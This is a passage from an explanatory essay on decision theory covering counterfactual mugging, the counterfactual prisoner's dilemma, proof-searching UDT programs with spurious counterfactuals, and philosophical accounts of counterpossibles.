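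This result is awkward for TDT. Yudkowsky defends TDT by arguing that causal and evidential agents who could modify themselves would choose to imitate a TDT agent in a large class of problems. By the same standard, a TDT agent who expected to play this game would modify itself, before the toss, into an agent who pays.

### Everyday versions of the bargain

One of Nesov's readers imagines the predictor instead saying, "I would have given you $10,000, but I simulated asking you for $100 and you refused." You would then wish you were someone who pays. The reader concludes that you should want to be that kind of person, and that such a person has to pay when asked. Another reader objects that heads and tails are no longer equally likely, because the predictor has already told you the result.

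A third reader proposed an everyday version of the bargain. A lottery company comes to your house with its last two $100 tickets, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbor Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Several readers thought you should pay him back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But this case differs from the original bargain because you will see Bob again and want him to take such chances for you in future. Bob also didn't make your winnings depend on whether you would have repaid him if the ticket had lost.

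A card game comes closer. You receive a high or a low card, each equally likely, and may show it to your opponent. Your opponent then states a probability p that the card is high, and earns more the more accurate p is. You lose $100 × p². If you have a low card, showing it costs you nothing, while hiding it costs $25 if your opponent thinks high and low are equally likely. But if you always show low cards, an opponent who knows this will conclude that a hidden card is high, and you will lose $100 whenever you have a high card. You therefore lose an average of $50 a game if you always show low cards, and $25 if you never show a card.

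So when you draw a low card, you give up $25 for the sake of a high card you didn't draw. This doesn't require a supernatural predictor, but your opponent does have to know your policy. Carl shows his low cards in a single game, but in repeated games, where opponents can learn his policy, even he has a reason to hide them.

### How much to forget

To get an expected value of $4,950, you have to judge the policy as though you didn't know how the coin fell. According to *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, the probability of 0.5 comes from the time before the predictor told you the result, when each outcome had that probability. But you knew even less at earlier times.

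For example, you once didn't know which predictor you would meet. One of Nesov's readers invents a rival who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first predictor. If p is the probability of meeting the rival, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better if p is less than about 33%. (The reader who worked this out got 9/29, or 31%, after entering the $100 payment as $1,000.)

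A strict follower of UDT should still take the rival into account when the first predictor is standing in front of them, since they might have met the rival instead. One reader thought this was obviously wrong and asked why anyone would use their old probabilities when they have better ones. But if you say you should ignore the rival because you know whom you have met, you need to explain why you shouldn't also ignore the case where the coin landed heads.

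The question is harder if the predictor uses mathematics instead of a coin. Suppose she tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even and asks for $100. She says that if it had been odd, she would have given you $10,000, provided she predicted that you would pay on hearing it was even. Before she told you, you would probably have thought odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying would again have gained you $4,950 on average. But the digit is 8 and could not have been odd, so the situation in which she gives you $10,000 is impossible.

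We can describe a consistent world in which the coin lands heads because she tossed it a little harder, but not one in which that digit of pi is odd. This difference may matter less than it seems to, because in a deterministic world the coin couldn't have landed heads either, given the way she tossed it. Beforehand, we can't rule out heads or an odd digit, because we don't know enough about the toss and haven't calculated the digit.

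A follower of UDT could set aside what they have observed but keep the mathematics they know. They would then pay after the coin toss and refuse after hearing about the digit. But many apparent coin tosses are mathematical. If a computer deals the cards in the card game using a pseudorandom number generator, each card follows mathematically from the generator's starting number. Someone who could calculate the deal would show their low cards, and would lose more on average than a player who couldn't.

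The follower of UDT could instead set aside mathematical knowledge as well, and pay in both cases. But they need arithmetic to work out that a policy is worth $4,950, so they can't compare policies without keeping some mathematics, and there is no obvious way to decide how much to keep. With a coin, they can at least go back to what they knew before the toss.

Setting aside too much also invites fraud. Suppose the predictor has a table of the digits of pi and makes offers only about digits she knows are even. She never pays anybody, and she collects $100 from everyone who insists on treating odd and even as equally likely. You would even find it hard to accuse her of lying, because she promised to pay only if something mathematically impossible happens. If she had fixed the terms before either of you knew the digit, a policy of paying would have been a good bet.

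On another view, the right amount of ignorance depends on what the other parties know. You and the predictor each know something about how the other decides. The policy should come from a decision procedure that uses only this common knowledge, and that procedure can then guide you both. It has to be small enough for both of you to know it, but large enough to reach a decision in the time available.

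This explains why you should pay a predictor who shared your ignorance and refuse one who had looked up the answer. It also means that you might judge the same offer differently depending on who makes it, so you would have to find out what the predictor knew and when. A predictor less honest than Nesov's would have a reason to mislead you about this.

### Why you might refuse

The simplest argument against paying is that the coin landed tails in every world that could be real, given what you know, and you are $100 better off in each of them if you refuse. In the version with pi, only one kind of world was ever possible, and refusers do better in it.

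Oesterheld (2017), in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, complains that decision theorists still disagree about seemingly basic problems such as Newcomb's. The principle in his title supports one-boxing if the predictor is perfect, because getting $1,001,000 is then impossible and should be ignored. But the same principle seems to imply that you shouldn't pay in counterfactual mugging, because you can't get the $10,000 once the coin has landed tails.

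In the LessWrong discussion of Oesterheld's post, a commenter pointed out that what counts as impossible depends on what you know. The $10,000 is possible until you learn how the coin fell. The commenter suggested limiting the principle to outcomes that are impossible when the agent makes the decision. For this version to support refusing to pay, you must make the decision after hearing the result. Followers of UDT say that the policy is what matters, and they judge it from an earlier time, when the reward was still possible.

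The same commenter noted that the argument from simulation supports paying. You might be a simulation who hears that the coin landed tails when it really landed heads, and paying would then win the real person $10,000. With these prizes, the argument works only if the probability that you are the simulation is above about 1%, rather than the 0.1% needed at the open box. Carl could then pay too, under the same conditions as before.

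### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and another LessWrong user, Cousin_It, independently changed the game so that the predictor asks you for $100 whichever way the coin falls. She then gives you $10,000 if she predicted that you would have paid had the coin fallen the other way. This version is called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two people each do better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Here the two people are you after heads and you after tails.

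| Your policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Suppose you know that the coin landed heads. If you hold fixed what you would have done after tails, you save $100 by refusing. If you reason the same way after tails, you never pay and end up with nothing. If you always pay, you end up $9,900 ahead however the coin falls.

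So a chooser who considers only the outcome that occurred, and treats each response separately, can win less after both heads and tails than one who ranks policies by their average winnings. The reverse can't happen as long as winnings depend only on the policy and the coin, because a policy that pays more after both heads and tails also has the higher average.

You can still consistently pay in this game and refuse in Nesov's, where nobody who pays after tails gets anything for it. In this game, people who always pay receive $10,000 in the real world. If you expect to reason the same way after heads and after tails, you can treat the two responses as one output. Paying is then correlated with a prediction that earns you money now, much as one-boxing is, and you needn't care about a case that didn't occur.

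For the same reason, it isn't clear whether a follower of TDT would pay. They pay if the diagram has one node for both responses. If it has a separate node for each, the output after heads influences only what they would have received after tails, so they refuse.

Charging $100 after heads and $200 after tails would weaken the link between the responses. The two requests are then different problems, so you can't assume that you would answer them alike. People who always pay still gain $9,900 or $9,800, but they have to compare policies to see why. This brings the game closer to Nesov's, though payers still receive real money.

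In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong replaces the reward with a threat. The predictor tosses a coin, predicts what you would have done if it had fallen the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. She then explains all this, tells you how the coin fell, and asks for $1. After you decide, she opens the envelope. If she predicted that you wouldn't have paid, she does $1 million of damage to you. People who always pay lose $1, and people who never pay lose $1 million.

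One commenter said he would refuse, because a version of him that doesn't exist can't be punished. Another replied that the first commenter had just told everyone what he would do if the coin had fallen the other way, that the predictor would have foreseen it too, and that the damage would happen to the real him. The first commenter then said he was no longer sure he understood who knew what and who got punished.

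Another commenter objected that the new version involves extortion, and that people may have good reason to refuse threats even if they accept bribes. Leong responded by adding the conditions that nobody will ever know what you did, that refusing can't deter the predictor, and that the predictor will never do this again. The original version doesn't need these conditions because the predictor only offers rewards.

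The predictor could also use a digit of pi in the original version. She tells you that the digit is even, asks for $100, and gives you $10,000 if she predicts that you would have paid on hearing that it was odd. No consistent world has an odd digit there, so her prediction must be about how you would respond to a false statement, as with the hitchhiker who could never be in town. People who would pay on hearing either parity still end up $9,900 ahead. Here you receive the reward in the actual world, and only what she imagines telling you is impossible.

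## A program that proves what its own choices lead to

FDT and UDT both ask what would follow if a fixed function returned something it doesn't return. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev, the Cousin_It of the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, worked with Nesov on a way to answer such questions using only proofs. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, replaces the chooser with a computer program that has access to its own code and to the code of the world around it. For each act a, the program looks for a proof of a statement of the form

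if I output a, the payoff is u

and then outputs the act with the highest u.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe how a program runs. "PA proves S" means that S follows from those axioms. Slepnev gives the program an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves a given statement, so the program never searches endlessly for a proof.

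"If" has its ordinary logical meaning here. "If P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. The program only has to prove ordinary statements and compare the numbers in them, so it doesn't seem to need a theory of counterpossibles.

### The open box in code

Slepnev's code describes the closed box. For an open box and a perfect predictor, the world could look like this:

```
def world():
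    if chooser("full") == "one-box":    # the prediction
        box, sight = 1000000, "full"
    else:
        box, sight = 0, "empty"
    if chooser(sight) == "one-box":     # the choice
        return box
    else:
        return box + 1000
```

As in the Haskell program that one of Leong's commenters wrote, the predictor runs the chooser on the input "full". To keep things simple, suppose the chooser's code makes it two-box immediately on the input "empty" and search for proofs only on the input "full". It can then prove two statements:

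- If chooser("full") is "one-box", the predictor fills the box. The second call also has the input "full", so it returns "one-box" again, and the payoff is $1,000,000.
- If chooser("full") is "two-box", the predictor leaves the box empty. The second call has the input "empty", so it returns "two-box", and the payoff is $1,000.

If the program finds these two proofs, it one-boxes. Both proofs follow from the code, and neither depends on knowing what the chooser will output on "full". In the second proof the box is empty, so the program, like Fiona, evaluates the choice to take two full boxes using a case in which it never sees two full boxes.

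Unfortunately, these may not be the proofs it finds.

### Taking $5 instead of $10

If the program one-boxes, then "the program two-boxes" is false, so every conditional that begins "if the program two-boxes" is true. It can end with "the payoff is zero", "the payoff is ten million dollars", or, in Slepnev's example, Santa appearing. Conditionals that we can prove only because the "if" part is false are called spurious counterfactuals.

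Spurious proofs would be harmless if the program could find them only after deciding, but a spurious proof can cause the decision that makes it valid. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows this with an easy choice. A program chooses $5 or $10 and receives that amount. To evaluate each option, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, uses the oracle to check whether PA proves that the option pays that amount, and records the first amount for which the answer is yes. Suppose it starts with $5 when evaluating the $5 option, but with $0 when evaluating the $10 option.

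Now assume, for the sake of argument, that PA proves that the program takes $5.

1. PA then also proves that the program doesn't take $10.
2. So PA proves "if the program takes $10, it gets $0", because the "if" part is provably false.
3. The program tries $0 first for the $10 option, so it records $0.
4. It records $5 for the $5 option, which PA can prove directly from the code.
5. Since $5 is more than $0, the program takes $5.

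So if PA proves that the program takes $5, the program does take $5. PA can prove this conditional too, because the argument uses only the program's code and basic facts about proofs.

We still have no reason to accept the assumption, but Löb's theorem makes it unnecessary. According to the theorem, if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S is true", then PA proves S. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true, yet PA can prove this about a particular statement only if it can prove the statement itself.

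The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if PA proves L, then S". Suppose PA proves L. It can then prove that it proves L, and from these two facts it can prove S. So whenever PA proves L, it proves S. We were given that if PA proves S, then S is true, so if PA proves L, then S is true. That is what L means, so we have proved L. This whole argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves L, and therefore S.

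If S is "the program takes $5", Löb's theorem implies that PA proves S. Assuming that PA proves only true statements, the program does take $5. It has made no logical mistake, since "if the program takes $10, it gets nothing" is true when the program doesn't take $10.

The program fails because of the order in which it tries the payoffs. Benson-Tilsen's result implies that, leaving ties aside, a program with two options picks the worse one exactly when the first payoff it tries for the better option is lower than both the first payoff it tries for the worse option and what the worse option actually pays. If our program had started with $10 when evaluating the $10 option, it would have taken the $10. The failure also requires that PA can prove facts about the search order, which it needs to get from "a proof exists" in step 2 to "the program records $0" in step 3.

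Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing this danger, and built a shorter example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). One program searches for a proof that a second program gets $5 if it takes $5, and at most $5 if it doesn't. It passes the proof to the second program, which checks it and acts on it. If such a proof existed, the first program would find it and the second would take $5, which would make both halves of the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore does exist, so the second program takes $5, and the proof it acts on is valid.

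Slepnev worries that this could happen by accident. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before paying out the $10. The natural proof that $10 is better has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof doesn't need to. A program that starts with whichever option seems likely to have the shorter proof could then find the spurious one first.

### Doing whatever you can prove you won't do

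Nesov's repair is a rule that the program applies before it looks for payoffs. If PA proves that the program will not perform some act, the program performs that act immediately. People call this "playing chicken with the universe".

The rule blocks the argument about the $5. If PA proved that the program takes $5, it would also prove that the program doesn't take $10. The rule would then make the program take the $10, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, this never happens, and the rule is never triggered.

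With the rule added, the program chooses correctly in the open-box problem. Suppose PA proved that two-boxing pays $42. PA also proves that two-boxing pays $1,000, and both can be true only if the program doesn't two-box. So PA would prove that the program doesn't two-box, and the rule would then make it two-box, which would make PA's conclusion false. If PA proves only truths, this can't happen. The only payoffs it proves are therefore $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the program one-boxes.

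Benson-Tilsen shows that a program can get the same protection by trying the highest possible payoff first for every option. If PA proved that the program would not take an option, it would also prove that the option pays the top prize, which could lead the program to take it. Among the simple programs he considers, this is the only search order that guarantees the best result whatever the options really pay.

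The repair has several drawbacks. No real computer has such an oracle. An earlier version avoided the oracle by searching only for proofs up to a certain length, but Slepnev complains that the description of the world doesn't determine what length to choose. The program also has to prevent itself from learning what it will do, and Benson-Tilsen says it is unclear whether a program that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule doesn't carry over easily to programs that use probabilities, either. The obvious version is to perform any act that has probability zero, but under one way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this rule might only make the act's probability infinitely small.

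One of Slepnev's readers suggested giving the program a tiny chance of acting at random, so that PA can't rule out any act. Slepnev replied that all copies of the program would then have to act randomly together, which is often unrealistic. Otherwise, the random acts can make two-boxing look better in the open-box problem. A program that normally one-boxes might two-box at random when it makes the real choice but not when the predictor runs it. The box would then be full, and the program would get $1,001,000.

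The rule also doesn't help when someone else evaluates the program. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an agent that can output High, Medium or Low for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and always outputs Low. Suppose we ask an algorithm that tries the best payoff first what this agent should do. If it considers Medium before High, it can prove that Medium pays 3, because the agent provably doesn't output Medium, and so it recommends Medium. We are in the same position when we ask what Carl should have done. We know his rule, so we can prove that he doesn't one-box, which makes every claim about what he would have won by one-boxing true in the logician's sense.

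In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong prefers to remove the self-knowledge explicitly. The chooser forgets everything about itself except that it takes $5 with some probability p and $10 otherwise. It can then compare the values of p and see that p = 0 is best. Leong regards playing chicken as a trick for making the chooser act as though it had forgotten.

### Treating the full box as a fact

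The program avoids trouble at the open box because it treats "full" only as an input. Suppose it instead updated in the usual way, adding "the box is full" to its axioms whenever it received that input. The code fills the box only for a program that one-boxes on "full", so the program could prove that it will one-box. It could therefore prove that two-boxing would pay any amount.

Nesov's rule makes things worse here. The program has proved that it won't two-box, so the rule makes it two-box. When the predictor runs the program on "full", she sees it two-box and leaves the box empty, so the program ends up with $1,000. The rule is safe only if the axioms are true, and "the box is full" isn't true while the predictor is still deciding whether to fill it.

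This is the same difficulty with impossible situations. In a note added to *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong says that Slepnev discussed it many years earlier and pointed out that inconsistent situations can produce spurious counterfactuals. The difficulty also gives Fiona a reason to use what she sees only to identify which output she is choosing.

### Shorter proofs

Perhaps we can recognise spurious conditionals by their longer proofs. In the open-box problem, the genuine proofs just trace a few lines of code, while a spurious proof first has to establish what the program will do. Suppose "if P, then Q" has a short proof, and "if P, then not Q" has a much longer proof or none. Scott Garrabrant conjectured informally that Q is then what would really happen if P were true. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post had suggested a similar test, and Slepnev replied that he could defeat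 it by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes Garrabrant's version without changing the formal system. An agent can choose act 1 or act 2. Act 2 yields 5. Act 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent (PA doesn't prove a contradiction) and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses act 1 if PA proves "if the agent chooses act 1, it gets 10", and act 2 otherwise.

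Almost all mathematicians believe PA is consistent, so act 1 would apparently pay 10. But PA proves that it would pay 0:

1. Suppose the agent chooses act 1 and PA is consistent.
2. The agent chooses act 1 only if its search succeeded, so PA proves "if the agent chooses act 1, it gets 10".
3. PA can also check that the search succeeded, so it proves that the agent chooses act 1, and therefore that it gets 10.
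4. Act 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so PA is inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

If the agent chooses act 1, PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. There is no proof that the payoff would be 10, and the agent chooses act 2. If we limit how long the agent may search, PA can prove both that act 1 leads to 0 and that it leads to 10. But the proof of 0 is short and any proof of 10 is longer than the limit, so Garrabrant's test still gives 0.

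The mistake in the argument is in step 2, which is an inference backward from the act to the proof search that caused it. In a causal diagram, Pearl's "do" prevents this by cutting the arrows that lead into the act, but nobody has a comparable operation for proofs.

### Are all counterpossibles true?

Philosophers had a similar problem before anyone wrote these programs. According to Robert Stalnaker and Lewis, "if P were true, Q would be true" holds if Q is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which P is true. If P is impossible, there are no such worlds to make the conditional false, so it is "vacuously" true whatever Q is.

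On this view, Fiona can't rank her options, because if her function can't return "two-box", every claim about what she would get by two-boxing is true.

In *Counterpossibles in Science*, Jenny (2018) uses examples from the theory of computation to argue that some counterpossibles are false. No algorithm can decide whether any given formula of logic is valid, that is, true on every interpretation. Jenny says that if there were such an algorithm, there would also be one for the halting problem, but not one for deciding which statements of arithmetic are true. The claim about the halting problem is useful mathematics. It would be a mistake to claim that there would also be an algorithm for arithmetic, even though that conditional has the same impossible "if" part. This makes it hard to accept that all counterpossibles are true.

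One alternative is to add impossible worlds, in which mathematical or logical falsehoods hold, and look at the ones most like ours. Another is to extend causal diagrams to include facts that couldn't have been otherwise. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek favors a third, in which supposing something impossible means temporarily changing what our words mean.

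Kocurek also uses this approach to answer Schwarz, who worried that supposing an impossibility would break the laws of probability. If the chooser supposes "A and not A", that sentence can get probability 1 under the meanings the chooser now gives "and" and "not". The theorist describing the chooser keeps the ordinary meanings, under which a contradiction still gets probability 0, so the laws hold.

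Kocurek, who follows CDT, thinks most people don't need to reason about counterpossibles. They don't know which function they use to decide, so they can suppose that they use a different one, which is possible. But a program that can read its own code may be certain which function it uses, and would still be certain whatever the function returned. A program with that certainty can't avoid the problem of counterpossibles, and a program choosing between $5 and $10 can be in this position.

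These accounts all allow "if the program took $10, it would get $10" to be true and "if the program took $10, it would get nothing" to be false, but the open box is harder. In the impossible world most like ours where Fiona's function returns "two-box" on "full", is the box empty, or is it full and the perfect predictor mistaken? If we instead change what "Fiona's function" means, do we also change what the predictor's calculation means? Kocurek says that context determines which changes are reasonable, but Carl and Fiona already disagree about what to change, so they need something more specific.

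### Supplying the graph

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to define an operation called "true" that would adjust all of Fiona's probabilities as though any given mathematical statement were true. They couldn't, so FDT, like CDT, needs to be given a graph. They call the remaining difficulty technical rather than philosophical. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) likewise say that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when algorithms are similar.

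A graph makes the choice between $5 and $10 easy, because an arrow runs from the program's output to its payoff. Fiona sets the output to "take $10", follows the arrow and reads off $10. Even if she has already proved that she will take $5, the proof has no effect, because setting the output disconnects it from anything she could have used to infer it.

But whoever drew the arrow had already worked out what would happen if she took the $10. Anyone can see that from the code here, but Soares and Fallenstein describe much harder cases. Another agent may run the same algorithm in a different programming language or in disguised form. It may copy you 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, in which case the graph also needs a source of randomness. Other algorithms may behave like yours without referring to it, and nobody has a rule for how they change when yours does.

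A proof-searching program doesn't need anyone to find its copies. If PA can prove that a disguised world program is equivalent to the original, the program can find the proof and make the same choice. This is the main advantage of using proofs, but proofs also introduce the problem of spurious counterfactuals. A graph avoids them, but only because somebody has found the copies in advance.

We could try to avoid both problems by swapping in a different program and seeing how much it earns. Benson-Tilsen notes that this correctly evaluates the options in his simple worlds. But as with the variant of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected, we would also have to replace the predictor's copy, which she may have disguised. A commenter on Slepnev's post observed that anyone who can find and replace every copy has already solved the problem.

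This makes "technical" seem too optimistic. The comparison with unproved conjectures doesn't help with $5 and $10, where the trouble comes from what PA can prove about the program's own choice. But Soares and Fallenstein also point out that if a certain class of hard problems turned out to be easy, much of the encryption on the internet would fail, and this still seems true even if somebody proves that the problems are hard. So people can apparently make sense of some counterpossibles, but the example doesn't show how to handle them in general. In the same paper, Soares and Fallenstein say it is unclear whether a satisfactory general method exists, or even whether the questions it would answer are meaningful.

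Yudkowsky and Soares's other defense is that, if the world is deterministic, Carl also imagines acts he can't perform. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, confirms that this is a difficulty. Suppose Carl takes $5 in a deterministic world. If he had taken $10, either something would have violated the laws of nature or the universe would have started out differently. Neither seems right, because his choice doesn't influence the laws or the distant past. Standard theories of counterfactuals have to accept one or the other, and Gallow thinks this causes trouble for CDT. He proposes a theory that avoids both.

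Soares and Fallenstein add that CDT needs someone to draw its causal graph. Carl's act is supposed to be a single node in that graph, but a real agent may consist of billions of transistors spread over several machines, and it isn't obvious where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.

So Carl can't object to Fiona merely because she imagines something that can't happen. But the worlds he imagines are at least logically consistent, and he doesn't need an arrow from his act to an earlier prediction. Fiona needs one from her function to the prediction, and the determinism of Carl's world doesn't settle where she should draw it.
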